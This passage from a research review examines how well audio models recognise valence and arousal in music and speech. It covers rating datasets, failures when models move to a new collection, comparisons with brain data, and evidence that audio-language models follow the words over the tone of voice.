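Disagreement among listeners explains much of the low early scores, but not the valence score in 2015. The limit for valence rose to .71 that year, yet the best program's score fell to .15. On arousal, the best program reached about four-fifths of the limit.

### Cues for arousal and valence

In the two years before the 2015 test, music with higher arousal ratings also tended to get higher valence ratings. For 2015, the organisers looked for songs that broke this pattern, including energetic music with negative valence and calm music with positive valence. Aljanaki and colleagues suspect that the programs had never learned cues specific to valence, because arousal had been a good enough substitute in the training clips.

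Models can use the same shortcut on PMEmo. *A Efficient Multimodal Framework for Large Scale Emotion Recognition* (2020) reports that its valence and arousal ratings correlate at .52. A model could therefore explain about 27% of the variance in valence (.52²) just from how energetic each chorus is. A valence score on PMEmo is convincing only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

Arousal is easy to predict because it depends on simple physical properties of the sound. *Affective Music Information Retrieval* (2015) lists loudness and timbre, the quality that makes a violin and a flute sound different on the same note. One team in the 2015 competition predicted arousal well using only eight numbers that described the sound's spectrum, including how noise-like it was. Another team had found a correlation of .66 between arousal and a measure of how far an audio file can be compressed.

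*EmotionBox* (2021) generated music to show that note density also affects the emotion listeners hear. The system set arousal through the number of notes in a given time and valence through the mix of pitches, which determines whether a piece sounds major or minor. Listeners recognised the emotion in its calm pieces more reliably than in those from a rival method, which tended to produce faster music. Controlling the pitches gave no significant advantage for valence, and the study concludes that major or minor mode alone cannot convey it.

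Other musical qualities do not separate valence from arousal either. *Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities* (2021) predicted emotion from seven qualities that people had rated, including melodiousness, dissonance and how minor the music sounds. On the PMEmo dataset, these qualities explained about 60% of the variance in arousal and 40% in valence, even though dissonance and minor harmony might seem to relate mainly to pleasantness.

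General-purpose models may also fail to recognise harmony from audio. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 44 piano chords as major, minor, dominant or diminished. It was right at most 52% of the time from audio, where guessing would give 25%, but 98 to 100% of the time when it received the notes as text. The model could therefore apply the definitions of these chords but often couldn't recognise the chords from sound. Some of its errors would hardly affect valence, such as mistaking a major chord for a dominant one, which is a major chord with an added note. Newer Google models might do better.

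Some information about valence comes from outside the music's sound. *Multi-Modality in Music* (2023) found that combining audio with lyrics improved predictions of valence in particular. A program without the lyrics would misjudge a cheerful tune with words about a break-up, for example. Familiarity probably matters too, since a song can remind someone of a wedding or a funeral. DEAM can't show how much, because listeners had heard the piece before in only 1% of sessions.

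### Old and current scores

Ratings of whole clips give a much better picture of progress on valence. Ching and Widmer (2025), in *A Study on the Data Distribution Gap in Music Emotion Recognition*, compare results on EmoMusic, the 744 clips that DEAM inherited from 2013. The measure is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is a clip's rating, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average rating. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and a negative score is worse than that.

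In 2013, a program using hand-designed sound features reached .54 for arousal but only .07 for valence. A 2021 program reached .67 and .56 using OpenL3, a neural network already trained on large amounts of audio. Ching and Widmer reached .71 and .64 using Jukebox, OpenAI's music-generating network. They trained a small network to predict the ratings from 4,800 activations in Jukebox's middle layer. The gap between arousal and valence shrank from .47 with the 2013 program to .07 with Jukebox.

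Large pretrained networks account for only part of that improvement. Ching and Widmer reached .42 for valence using the same small network with a simple, long-established description of the spectrum in place of Jukebox. Much of the rise from .07 therefore came from a better way of learning from the features, and Jukebox added another .22. Arousal may also have helped, because valence and arousal ratings are strongly correlated in the 2013 clips.

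These scores are not comparable with those in the competition table. An *R*² of .64 means a program can tell which clips have higher valence, while the competition tested whether it can follow changes within a clip. Listeners also seem to agree more about whole clips than about changes within them. A program's *R*² cannot normally exceed the reliability of the ratings, so the reliability of the average valence ratings must be around .64 or higher, compared with an alpha of .28 for the traces from the same year. The estimate is imprecise because the test set contained only about 74 clips.

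Later models still score low at tracking emotion as it changes over time. In MERP, Koh and colleagues' best simple network correlated with the average ratings at .35 for arousal and .13 for valence. *Predicting emotion from music videos* (2022) compared models with the agreement among human annotators. A simple linear model was not significantly worse than the annotators on arousal, but no linear model matched them on valence. Because annotators agree poorly with one another, even a model that matched them on arousal would have room to improve.

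### Learning a collection's habits

A program that does well on one collection can fail completely on another. Ching and Widmer trained programs on each of five collections and tested them on the others. The collections were EmoMusic, DEAM, PMEmo and two sets of classical music, WTC (six pianists' recordings of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*) and WCMED (200 recordings of works by various composers). The program trained on EmoMusic scored −.08 for arousal and .17 for valence on PMEmo, although both collections consist mainly of popular music. On WCMED, it scored −1.12 for arousal and −.56 for valence.

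One likely reason is that Jukebox's activations reveal which collection a clip comes from. When Ching and Widmer plotted the activations in two dimensions, each collection formed a separate cluster, except for EmoMusic and DEAM, which overlapped because they share clips. A program can then learn that music with a certain recording quality or style tends to get certain ratings, which helps it predict ratings within that collection but misleads it on others.

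Chroma features were the only kind that did not separate the collections in this way. They measure how strongly each of the twelve notes of the scale is present, in any octave, so they describe harmony and ignore most differences in instruments and recording. Alone, they predicted EmoMusic ratings poorly, scoring .26 for each dimension. Adding them to Jukebox lowered the score on EmoMusic slightly but much reduced the program's error on WCMED, which it had never trained on.

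| Training music | Features | Arousal *R*² on WCMED | Valence *R*² on WCMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoMusic | Jukebox | −1.12 | −.56 |
| EmoMusic | Jukebox and chroma | .23 | −.23 |
| EmoMusic, PMEmo and WTC | Jukebox | .34 | −.17 |
| EmoMusic, PMEmo and WTC | Jukebox and chroma | .37 | .19 |

The final combination also scored about .83 on both dimensions for DEAM, but that result is weak evidence of how well it handles new music. DEAM includes the EmoMusic clips, most of which were in the training set, so the program had probably already learned from about a third of the test clips. WCMED is the fairer test, and the best valence score on it was only .19.

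A program could put the pieces in a sensible order and still get a negative *R*² if the collections' scales don't line up, because *R*² also penalises predictions that are all too high or too low. Ching and Widmer rescaled each collection's ratings separately, and the WCMED scores came from listeners choosing between pairs of pieces, while most of the other collections used direct ratings. Listeners may also shift their standards, for example by calling a minor-key prelude very negative when they have heard only Bach. A correlation for each pair of collections would help separate these problems from a real failure to recognise valence.

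Results from seven human-rated qualities suggest that the gap is partly avoidable. The program in *Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions*, trained on DEAM and tested on PMEmo, still explained 50% of the variance in arousal and 30% in valence. Ching and Widmer's program scored .02 and −.27 on the same transfer, but the two studies processed and scaled their data differently, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Reducing the sound to a few qualities that people recognise may remove patterns specific to one dataset. It also removes useful detail, since similar features scored only .39 and .38 on EmoMusic, far below Jukebox.

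A program trained on pop songs could work well for sorting a similar pop catalogue. Before using it on classical or non-Western music, a service should collect some listeners' ratings of that music and check the program against them, because a program can score well on a standard collection and still misjudge other kinds of music.

### Changing the sound

Researchers can also test what a model relies on by altering the sound and seeing how its answer changes. In *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models*, Katsis, Lyberatos and colleagues (2025) applied six common studio effects, such as distortion, reverb and echo, at ten strengths. They tested three large pretrained models: MERT, which learned from music; CLAP, which learned to match sounds with written descriptions; and Qwen2-Audio, which answers questions about sound. They left the models unchanged and trained a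 small classifier on each one's activations to predict emotion.

Heavy distortion made all three models' classifiers predict anger more often and calmness less often on pop piano clips labelled as excitement, anger, sadness or calmness. Other effects gave mixed results. More chorus, which thickens a sound with slightly detuned copies, made the CLAP and MERT classifiers predict calmness more often, while more delay made the CLAP and Qwen2-Audio classifiers predict anger more often.

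Distortion also lowered the F1 score by .35 to .39 on these clips, but Katsis and colleagues scored the altered clips against labels that listeners had given to the originals. A calm piano piece may well sound angry to people too when it is heavily distorted, in which case the models were right to change their answers. Without new human ratings, which Katsis and colleagues suggest for future work, the study can show only what the models are sensitive to, not whether distortion made them less human-like.

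It also doesn't show whether the change came from valence or arousal, because anger and calmness differ in both. Distortion makes a sound harsher and richer in high frequencies, so a model that responded only to arousal might show the same shift. A stricter test would change one cue at a time, for example by turning a major melody into a minor one at the same loudness and tempo, and have both people and models rate each version.

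### Comparing similarities directly

Predicting ratings doesn't test whether a model represents sounds as similar when people hear them as similar. Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025) made this comparison for timbre in *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*. They collected 2,614 human similarity ratings of pairs drawn from 334 sounds in 21 datasets. In most datasets, the sounds had the same pitch and similar loudness, so listeners had to judge timbre.

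Tian and colleagues used a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each sound, they ranked the other sounds in its dataset by distance from it in a model's representation, then compared that ranking with the human one. They also measured agreement on triplets in which people find sound A clearly closer to B than to C. A model gets a triplet right when its representation also places A closer to B than to C. Comparing sounds only within their own dataset avoids mixing scales from different experiments.

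CLAP matched listeners best when Tian and colleagues summarised its activations using a technique from software that copies the style of a painting. They took the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the whole sound and combined the results from several layers. CLAP's ordinary output matched listeners less well. A low RSA score may therefore reflect how researchers summarised the activations, even if the model contains the relevant information.

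CDPAM also matched human judgments of timbre poorly, even though it was trained on people's judgments of small distortions in audio. A simple spectral description with no learning did better than many of the trained networks. If learning to judge sound quality as people do doesn't carry over to timbre, there is little reason to assume that a match on either carries over to emotion.

There appears to be no comparable RSA study of musical valence. The nearest work, *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music* (2026), used RSA to test whether networks treat notes an octave apart as alike. They did after training on musical tasks, but not after mere exposure to music. The result is indirectly relevant because harmony is one of the cues to valence, but the study compared the networks with theoretical models of pitch, not with listeners' emotions.

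Such a study could use the existing DEAM dataset. It could calculate human distances between clips from DEAM's whole-clip valence ratings and estimate a noise ceiling from the individual ratings, which are public. The main confounds to control for would be arousal and genre.

### What music shares with speech

An excited speaker and an excited piece of music both tend to be loud and fast. Coutinho and Schuller (2017), in *Shared acoustic codes underlie emotional communication in music and speech*, tested how far such cues overlap by training neural networks on music and testing them on speech, and vice versa. They used about an hour and a half of music, from Baroque to heavy metal and film scores, and nearly two hours of conversations in French. All the networks received the same 260 acoustic features each second and predicted how valence and arousal changed over time.

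| Trained on | Tested on | Arousal *r* | Valence *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| music | music | .52 | .18 |
| speech | music | .52 | .26 |
| speech | speech | .82 | .45 |
| music | speech | .69 | .23 |

A network trained only on speech predicted arousal in music as well as one trained on music. Transfer from music to speech was weaker but still substantial. This is good evidence that music and speech share cues to arousal. It agrees with earlier work by Coutinho, which found that loudness, speed and pitch contour, among other features, predict emotion in both.

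The evidence on valence is much weaker. The network trained on speech did significantly better on music than the one trained on music, but its correlation of .26 accounts for only about 7% of the variance. The two networks scored only .13 and .09 on the concordance correlation, a stricter measure that also penalises errors in level and scale. Some of the poor performance may come from the features, which engineers designed for speech. Coutinho and Schuller note that an earlier study improved predictions for music by adding a few features for duration, dissonance and sharpness.

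The speech raters also watched video of the speakers as they listened, so smiles and words could have influenced their valence ratings. This makes the score of .45 on speech harder to interpret, because a network that receives only acoustic features could not recover everything the raters responded to.

### Individual listeners

The average rating of a song may not match any listener's experience of it. In MERP, Koh and colleagues found that people under 25 gave higher valence ratings than older groups, while people whose favourite genre was classical gave more neutral ones. Arousal ratings differed between listeners in the United States and India, and between people with and without musical training.

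Some of these differences may have nothing to do with perception. The cursor started at neutral, so anyone who moved it late or rarely would appear to hear the music as neutral. Koh and colleagues point out that about 73% of the Indian group lacked the platform's qualification for reliable workers, and that unqualified workers gave more neutral ratings. The statistical tests also treated each person's dozen or so ratings as if they came from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

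However, Koh and colleagues' data cleaning probably hid some real differences. They removed 81 people whose ratings of any of four test songs strayed too far from the DEAM average for at least half the song. This rule removes careless raters, but also attentive people who hear those songs in an unusual way.

Adding a single fact about the listeners, such as their age group or musical training, did not improve the predictions. The best correlation for valence fell from .13 to .10. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the programs then had to predict a separate average for each group, and some of those averages came from very few people. But the result fits the findings on pictures, where a person's ratings of other images were more informative than a demographic profile.

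In *MusicTwins*, Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) used much richer information about each person. They had a language model summarise the background, personality, style and relationship with music of each of 85 Reddit users, based on the user's writings. They then trained Audio Flamingo Next, a model that can process recordings, to answer questions about music as each user would. The model could also look up the user's earlier comments.

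Training raised the model's score for musical responses from 45.5 to 56.7 out of 100 on 600 questions about ten people who were not in the training data. The untrained model also had access to the summaries and comments, so the gain came from learning how to use them. But the overall score includes questions the model could answer by finding an old comment and questions it should decline to answer. On questions that required listening and extrapolating from what was known about the person, the score rose from 31.5 to 40.7. Another language model graded these answers from 1 to 5, and 40.7 corresponds to an average grade of about 2.6.

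*MusicTwins* does not measure valence separately. Its answers are text rather than ratings, and emotional response is one of five kinds, alongside what people notice, associate with the music, like and do. The recordings were mostly classical, and training used at most 30 seconds of each. Researchers could test whether the model predicts how a particular person hears valence by having the same people rate the valence of new pieces, then checking whether the model's predictions fit each person's ratings better than the group average does.

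## In speech, do models respond to the voice or to the words?

Speech conveys emotion through both tone of voice and words, and the two can disagree, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a miserable voice. A model might therefore match listeners' ratings fairly well by recognising the words and ignoring the tone. People can recognise emotion without understanding the words. In *On the Time Course of Vocal Emotion Recognition*, Pell and Kotz (2011) had 48 listeners judge the emotion in nonsense sentences such as "The rivix jolled the silling", where only the voice conveys the speaker's feelings.

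### How the brain responds to emotional voices

Giordano, Whiting and colleagues (2021), in *The representational dynamics of perceived voice emotions evolve from categories to dimensions*, studied voices without words. They took recordings of two actors voicing the vowel "ah" in anger, fear, disgust, pleasure and a neutral tone, and blended them in steps of 25% to make 78 sounds, each about 0.8 seconds long. Ten people heard the sounds over eight sessions, four in an fMRI scanner, which shows where brain activity occurs, and four in an MEG scanner, which tracks it by the millisecond. Afterwards, the listeners rated each sound's valence and arousal and how strongly it expressed each of the four emotions. They also rated how different each pair of sounds from the same actor seemed.

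Giordano and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each person's brain activity with that person's own ratings. They built one dissimilarity matrix from the ratings of the four emotion categories, one from the valence ratings and one from the arousal ratings. They then measured what each matrix explained about brain activity beyond what the other two matrices and the acoustic differences between the sounds could explain.

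How different two voices seemed depended mostly on the emotion categories, with a correlation of .37, compared with .09 for arousal and .05 for valence. The valence correlation was not quite significant. In the brain, categories outweighed valence and arousal 157 milliseconds after a sound began, in a part of the right temporal lobe that processes sound. By 717 milliseconds, valence and arousal together outweighed categories in nearly the same area. Valence on its own was clearest at 757 milliseconds, in the insula.

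Valence scored low partly because of the study's design. Anger, fear and disgust are all unpleasant, so the category ratings already separate the pleasant voices from most of the others, and the analysis doesn't count that overlap toward valence. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the study had only ten listeners and one positive emotion. But *Automatic Brain Categorization of Discrete Auditory Emotion Expressions* gives some independent support for the early response to categories. It reports brain responses that separate vocal emotions at least partly independently of acoustic features. A model could therefore match the human brain well at one moment and poorly half a second later, depending on whether it sorts voices into categories or arranges them by valence and arousal.

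### Acted speech, natural speech and scoring

Most speech models learn from collections of recordings that people have labelled for emotion. Three of them appear in much of the research.

| Collection | Speech | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | natural speech from podcasts, about 84 hours in version 1.7 and 166 in version 1.10 | valence, arousal and dominance, from 1 to 7 |
| IEMOCAP | ten actors talking in pairs, scripted and improvised, about 12 hours | ten emotion categories |
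| RAVDESS | 24 actors speaking two fixed sentences, 1,440 clips | eight emotion categories |

In RAVDESS, actors speak the same two sentences in every emotion, so a model has to use the voice to tell the emotions apart. In MSP-Podcast and IEMOCAP, the words usually reveal some of the emotion.

Actors also tend to exaggerate, which makes their emotions easier to recognise, so a model that does well on RAVDESS may still struggle with ordinary conversation. Natural recordings, however, rarely capture strong emotion. *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, a comparison of posed and spontaneous vocal expression, points to a lack of studies of intense spontaneous emotion and leaves open whether such speech has a distinct vocal pattern for each emotion.

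For ratings on a scale, researchers usually score a model with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC),

CCC = 2*ρσ*ᵧ*σ*ₚ / (*σ*ᵧ² + *σ*ₚ² + (*μ*ᵧ − *μ*ₚ)²),

where *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between the human ratings and the model's predictions, *σ*ᵧ and *σ*ₚ are their standard deviations, and *μ*ᵧ and *μ*ₚ their averages. A CCC of 1 requires the predictions to equal the ratings. If the predictions rank every clip perfectly but vary only half as much as the ratings, the CCC is .80. If they vary by the right amount but are all one standard deviation too high, it is .67. An ordinary correlation would be 1 in both cases.

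### The valence gap

For years, speech models predicted arousal much better than valence, a difference researchers call the valence gap. Coutinho and Schuller's networks, which showed that music and speech share cues to arousal, had this gap on speech as well as music.

The gap narrowed when researchers used large networks such as wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting what belongs in hidden stretches of sound. Wagner and colleagues (*Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*) took a version that had learned from 63,000 hours of speech and trained it further on the ratings in MSP-Podcast. It reached a CCC of .745 for arousal and .634 for valence, compared with .377 for valence from an earlier leading system.

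Developers designed wav2vec 2.0 mainly to help transcribe speech, so the improvement may have come from the words. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* by removing the emotion from the voice. They transcribed the podcast clips automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral tone. They then gave the new recordings to the model and compared its predictions with people's ratings of the original clips.

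| Model and recordings | Arousal CCC | Valence CCC |
|---|---|---|
| fully trained on emotion, original speech | .745 | .634 |
| fully trained on emotion, neutral synthetic speech | .041 | .386 |
| only the output layer trained on emotion, neutral synthetic speech | .014 | .015 |

The model lost nearly all its ability to predict arousal but kept 61% of its score for valence. Using little more than the words, it predicted valence about as well as the earlier system had on real speech. The last row suggests that this information is not easily usable in wav2vec 2.0 until the model has been trained on emotion ratings.

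Cheerful words and a cheerful voice usually occur together, so either one could support many of the same predictions, and the 61% can't be read as the share of the original score that came from words. The figure also probably understates how much a model can infer from the words. The transcription software got about a third of them wrong, and the synthetic voice may have lowered the CCC further by making all the predictions slightly too high or too low.

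Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also had the synthesiser read short test sentences about air travel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave sentences like "That was an excellent flight" an average valence of .69, compared with .57 for sentences with a neutral adjective and .40 for those with a negative one. Adding "not" lowered the positive sentences to .51, as it should. But it also lowered the neutral ones to .45 and the negative ones to .37, even though "not dreadful" is more positive than "dreadful". Only the change for neutral sentences was statistically significant. Words such as "really" and "somewhat" made no significant difference.

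The model therefore seems to treat "not" as a mildly unpleasant word. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suspect that it learned this from the podcasts, where clips with more negations tended to have slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −.14). This improves its predictions on average but makes them wrong when someone says that something wasn't bad.

Models can reasonably use the words to judge valence, because the people who rated the podcasts heard them too. A model that ignored the words would match those people less well. Human listeners also have something like a valence gap. *Subjective Evaluation of Basic Emotions from Audio–Visual Data* reports that people found it easier to tell active speech from passive speech than positive from negative. They judged activity mainly by pitch, intensity and loudness, and valence mostly by timing and what the speaker said.

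### What the networks keep and lose

A network that learns to recognise words may discard parts of the voice that don't help with that task. *Exploration of a Self-Supervised Speech Model* (Li, Mohamied and colleagues, 2022) tested for this in a smaller wav2vec 2.0 model with 12 main layers, by measuring how closely the activations at each layer matched known acoustic features. The model seemed to hardly represent voice quality, meaning tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness that can make a voice sound rough or shaky.

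They also trained a small classifier on each layer to recognise emotions in RAVDESS, where the words give no clue to the emotion. Accuracy peaked at about 71% near the middle of the network, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight emotions, and fell to 53% at the last layer. In a version further trained to transcribe speech, using 960 hours of audiobooks, the best layer reached 70% and the last layer 47%. The middle layers therefore carry plenty of information about the voice, and a system that uses only the last layer will miss much of it.

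Predictions of valence and arousal also draw on different layers. *Leveraging Semantic Information for Efficient Self-Supervised Emotion Recognition with Audio-Textual Distilled Models* (De Oliveira, Raj Prabhu and Gerkmann, 2023) used learned weights to combine the layers of HuBERT, a similar network. The first four layers received the most weight for arousal, and the ninth and tenth received the most for valence. Earlier research on wav2vec 2.0 had found more information about meaning in those two layers.

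The same study shows that the valence gap had not closed. On MSP-Podcast clips from shows absent from its training data, a large wav2vec 2.0 model scored .462 for arousal and .263 for valence. Adding a written transcript raised the valence score to .347 but barely changed the arousal score, so the model had evidently missed some of the information about valence in the words. These scores come from a later version of MSP-Podcast than Wagner and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But the valence score fell by 44% from familiar shows to new ones, and the arousal score by only 26%, which suggests that the cues a model learns for valence are more specific to particular speakers or topics than those it learns for arousal.

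### Audio-language models

An audio-language model takes recordings as well as text and answers in words, so a user can ask it how a speaker feels. In principle, it could combine tone and meaning as people do. *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of such models, compared 14 of them with three systems that first transcribe the speech and then give the text to GPT-4o. The transcripts leave out tone of voice, so if these three systems do well, the words were enough to answer the questions.

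*AHELM* tested emotion recognition with two sets of clips from television comedies. In MELD, taken from *Friends*, a system chooses one of seven emotions. In MUStARD, it decides whether a remark is sarcastic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| System | Emotion (MELD) | Sarcasm (MUStARD) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe, then GPT-4o | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| Whisper, then GPT-4o | 55.2% | 56.5% |
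| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 36.8% | 66.1% |

The three systems given only transcripts took the top three places on MELD, ahead of every model that received the actors' audio. A high MELD score is therefore poor evidence that a model detects emotion in the voice. On sarcasm, the same three systems all ranked in the lower half. That fits the idea that tone matters more for sarcasm, but the transcripts also left out who was speaking, which can be just as important for recognizing it.

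The 14 audio-language models all date from 2024 or 2025. A later benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, *SEABED* (2026), reports that models do better with audio than with transcripts across its tasks overall. On emotion, its six models scored no worse in Thai (43% on average) than in Indonesian (40%), although pitch in Thai distinguishes words as well as conveying emotion, which could make emotion harder to recognize. *SEABED* can't completely separate tone of voice from words, which would require speech processed to keep the melody and remove the words.

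### When tone and words conflict

Recordings in which the voice and words express different emotions give a clearer answer. In one clip from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a speaker says "You're right, the party's fantastic" in an irritated voice, and the model labels the speaker as excited.

Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, produced such conflicts on a large scale. They took positive, neutral and negative sentences from Reddit and used voice cloning to speak them in the tone of actors who sounded happy, sad, angry, disgusted or neutral. In one example, a happy voice says "The client canceled the entire project after we worked all weekend". Models had to name both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. The table gives the share of clips for which they got both right.

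| Voice | Words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | negative | .88 | .74 | .88 | .51 |
| angry | positive | .02 | .27 | .44 | .00 |
| happy | positive | .16 | .10 | .70 | .52 |
| happy | negative | .00 | .01 | .13 | .00 |
| sad | negative | .17 | .30 | .16 | .12 |
| sad | positive | .00 | .02 | .02 | .00 |

Random guessing among five emotions and three sentiments would get both right about 7% of the time. Most of the scores for conflicting clips are lower than that, which uncertainty alone would not explain. The models almost never gave an answer in which the voice and the words disagreed. When Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 reported an angry voice with positive words, they were right more than 80% of the time, so their answers must have reflected some information about the voice, but it rarely outweighed the words.

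The clips were hard for people too. Three listeners judged the voice in 150 of them, and their majority answer matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time, so a perfect score is unrealistic. However, this figure covers all combinations of voice and words, and only the voice half of the task. The models were also poor at recognising sad voices when the words were negative, so conflict between voice and words explains only part of their difficulty with sadness. A helpline using one of these models to flag callers who say they are fine but sound miserable would miss nearly all of them.

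Training can reduce the problem. After Chen and colleagues trained the three open models on their clips, the models did much better on new clips of the same kind and could still transcribe speech accurately. A simple classifier could also detect the emotion in the voice more easily from the models' deeper layers.

Another test, *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), used sentences spoken in seven styles. A model called Chroma answered "angry" for "Go to hell!" in every style, including laughter, and "neutral" for every version of a weather forecast. Chroma identified the tone correctly 22.6% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer model from the same developer as Qwen2-Audio, reached 53.7%. One of its typical errors was to call sad speech "sleepy". *Heard but Not Heeded* treats this as a correct reading of the voice with an imprecise label, since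 sad speech is often slow and quiet. But sadness is unpleasant and sleepiness is about neutral in Russell's circle, so the model got the arousal roughly right and the valence wrong.

Conflict between tone and words also reduces the accuracy of specialised speech models. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) compares eight approaches and finds that most do well on standard collections, including RAVDESS, but less well when the two conflict. One of its examples is a soldier recording a loving message to his parents in a voice that trembles with fear. High scores on the standard collections may also partly reflect familiarity with the recordings. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) notes that two audio-language models, including Audio Flamingo 3, were trained on widely used emotion recordings.

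These tests mostly use staged or synthetic conflicts, which may be more extreme than those in everyday speech. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured the conflict already present in three existing collections. For each clip, they calculated the valence, arousal and dominance of the words from the NRC-VAD list and those of the voice from a wav2vec 2.0 model, then took the distance *d* between the two. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances, one for clips that agree and one for clips that conflict. The probability that a clip conflicts is then

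*p* = *π*₂*N*₂(*d*) / (*π*₁*N*₁(*d*) + *π*₂*N*₂(*d*)),

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the heights of the two curves at *d*, and *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the shares of clips that belong to each. These probabilities correlated with people's judgments of conflict at .65.

In all three collections, models given the audio made more errors on clips with more conflict, even after Jing and Laban controlled for which emotion was correct. When models received only the transcript, the effect was inconsistent, and in one collection using a different model on the same text reversed it. This makes it unlikely that conflicting clips are harder only because their wording is unclear. The models included GPT-audio-1.5, which Jing and Laban tested in June 2026, so the problem extends beyond the small open models in the other studies.

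The score probably detects conflicts in arousal better than conflicts in valence. The wav2vec 2.0 model that rated the voices was trained on MSP-Podcast, like the one that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues examined, so its valence ratings probably depend partly on the words. When a sad voice speaks happy words, the model may rate the voice as too positive and make the conflict look smaller than it is.

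People also take longer or make more errors when tone and words disagree, and can't fully ignore one while attending to the other, according to research that Jing and Laban review. But in work also covered by that review, Ben-David and colleagues found that tone often outweighs words in the emotion people hear. Most of the models give more weight to the words. This difference is easy to miss in ordinary speech, where tone and words usually agree. It matters most in sarcasm, politeness and concealed distress, where listeners rely on tone to work out what the words mean.

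### Comparing models with brain recordings

In *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of 12 open audio-language models with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. The EEG came from 49 people listening to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and, in a second data set, 19 people listening to similar natural speech. Here the items in each dissimilarity matrix are moments within a sentence. A high score means that moments that produce similar brain activity also produce similar model activations.

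Which model appears most human-like depends on the metric. On the *Alice* recordings, GLM-4-Voice had the highest RSA score using Spearman's correlation (.203), and the larger of two Ultravox models had the lowest (.138). With centred kernel alignment (CKA), the larger Ultravox model scored highest (.281), and GLM-4-Voice was among the lower scorers (.201). The second data set showed a similar split. Yang and colleagues used eight metrics, but linear CKA and the RV coefficient gave identical scores for every model, so they count as one piece of evidence.

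The split may partly come from how the models divide up speech. Yang and colleagues matched the EEG to each model's own sequence of audio tokens, so a model that uses fewer tokens has fewer items per sentence, which raises its CKA score by chance. Random numbers with 20 model components and 60 electrodes would score about .25 with 100 tokens and .39 with 50, by the earlier formula. Real recordings have fewer independent dimensions than random numbers, which lowers these values, but differences in token count could still change the ranking.

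All the best scores were significant in a test that shuffled the moments within a sentence. However, brain activity and model activations both change gradually, whatever the speaker is saying. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, which makes the real order stand out from the shuffled ones. A stricter test would compare the EEG from one sentence with a model's activations for another sentence of the same length.

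Yang and colleagues also report that sentences with "negative" prosody had lower rank-based scores (Spearman RSA and Kendall's correlation) than other sentences, but higher scores on CKA and similar measures. They suggest that negative emotion strengthens the overall link between brain and model but disturbs its finer structure.

This result probably isn't about valence. No listener rated the sentences; Yang and colleagues calculated valence with a formula that gives a weight of .55 to pitch and smaller weights to two features of the sound's spectrum. A "negative" sentence is therefore mostly one that the narrator read at a lower pitch than usual. Listeners use pitch mainly to judge how active a speaker sounds, so the formula may instead separate calm sentences from lively ones. The 78 sounds from Giordano and colleagues would make a better test, because they contain no words and each listener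 rated their valence. Researchers could run the same models on them and check whether any layer matches the early or the late brain response.

### Whose hearing is the standard?

The human ratings in these collections are averages, so a model that matched them perfectly would still be wrong for listeners who respond very differently. For example, many autistic people have auditory hypersensitivity, which can make sounds that others barely notice intensely unpleasant.

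*Audio emotion recognition for atypical hearing* (Roussel, 2026) describes a doctoral project that aims to use a few ratings from a hypersensitive listener to predict how that person will respond to new sounds. No collection of emotional sounds has ratings from such listeners yet, so the first stage used ratings from neurotypical people. Roussel used the sound-and-text model CLAP to estimate each sound's valence and arousal from how closely it matched 36 words and phrases placed around Russell's circle. The sounds were everyday noises and soundscapes, not speech.

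Before further training, CLAP's ranking of 78 test sounds by valence was unrelated to people's (a correlation of −.09). After it trained on ratings of 624 other sounds from the same collection, the correlation was .71. On 1,213 soundscapes from a different collection, the same training raised the correlation from .23 to .68 for arousal but only from .62 to .65 for valence. A model can therefore learn a group's responses from a few hundred rated sounds, although one hypersensitive person could probably rate far fewer without distress.

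Roussel's main concern is that CLAP already tends strongly to arrange sounds as typical listeners would, which could hide what is unusual about one person. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, because even an unusual listener probably agrees with the average about many sounds. The informative cases are sounds that the person finds much more unpleasant than most people do. If the adapted model still predicts the average rating for those, it has not learned how that person hears.

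Other differences between groups may be smaller. In *Universal and culture-tuned neural codes for vocal emotion*, 22 Asian and 19 Western listeners heard emotional voices from Japanese and Canadian actors during fMRI scans. A classifier could identify the emotions from activity in several brain regions. Culture had modest effects, mainly that happy and neutral voices were easier to identify when the actors were Japanese. But the voices were short wordless sounds, and cultures could differ more in how people weigh tone against words.

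## Does a model's representation of valence affect what it does?

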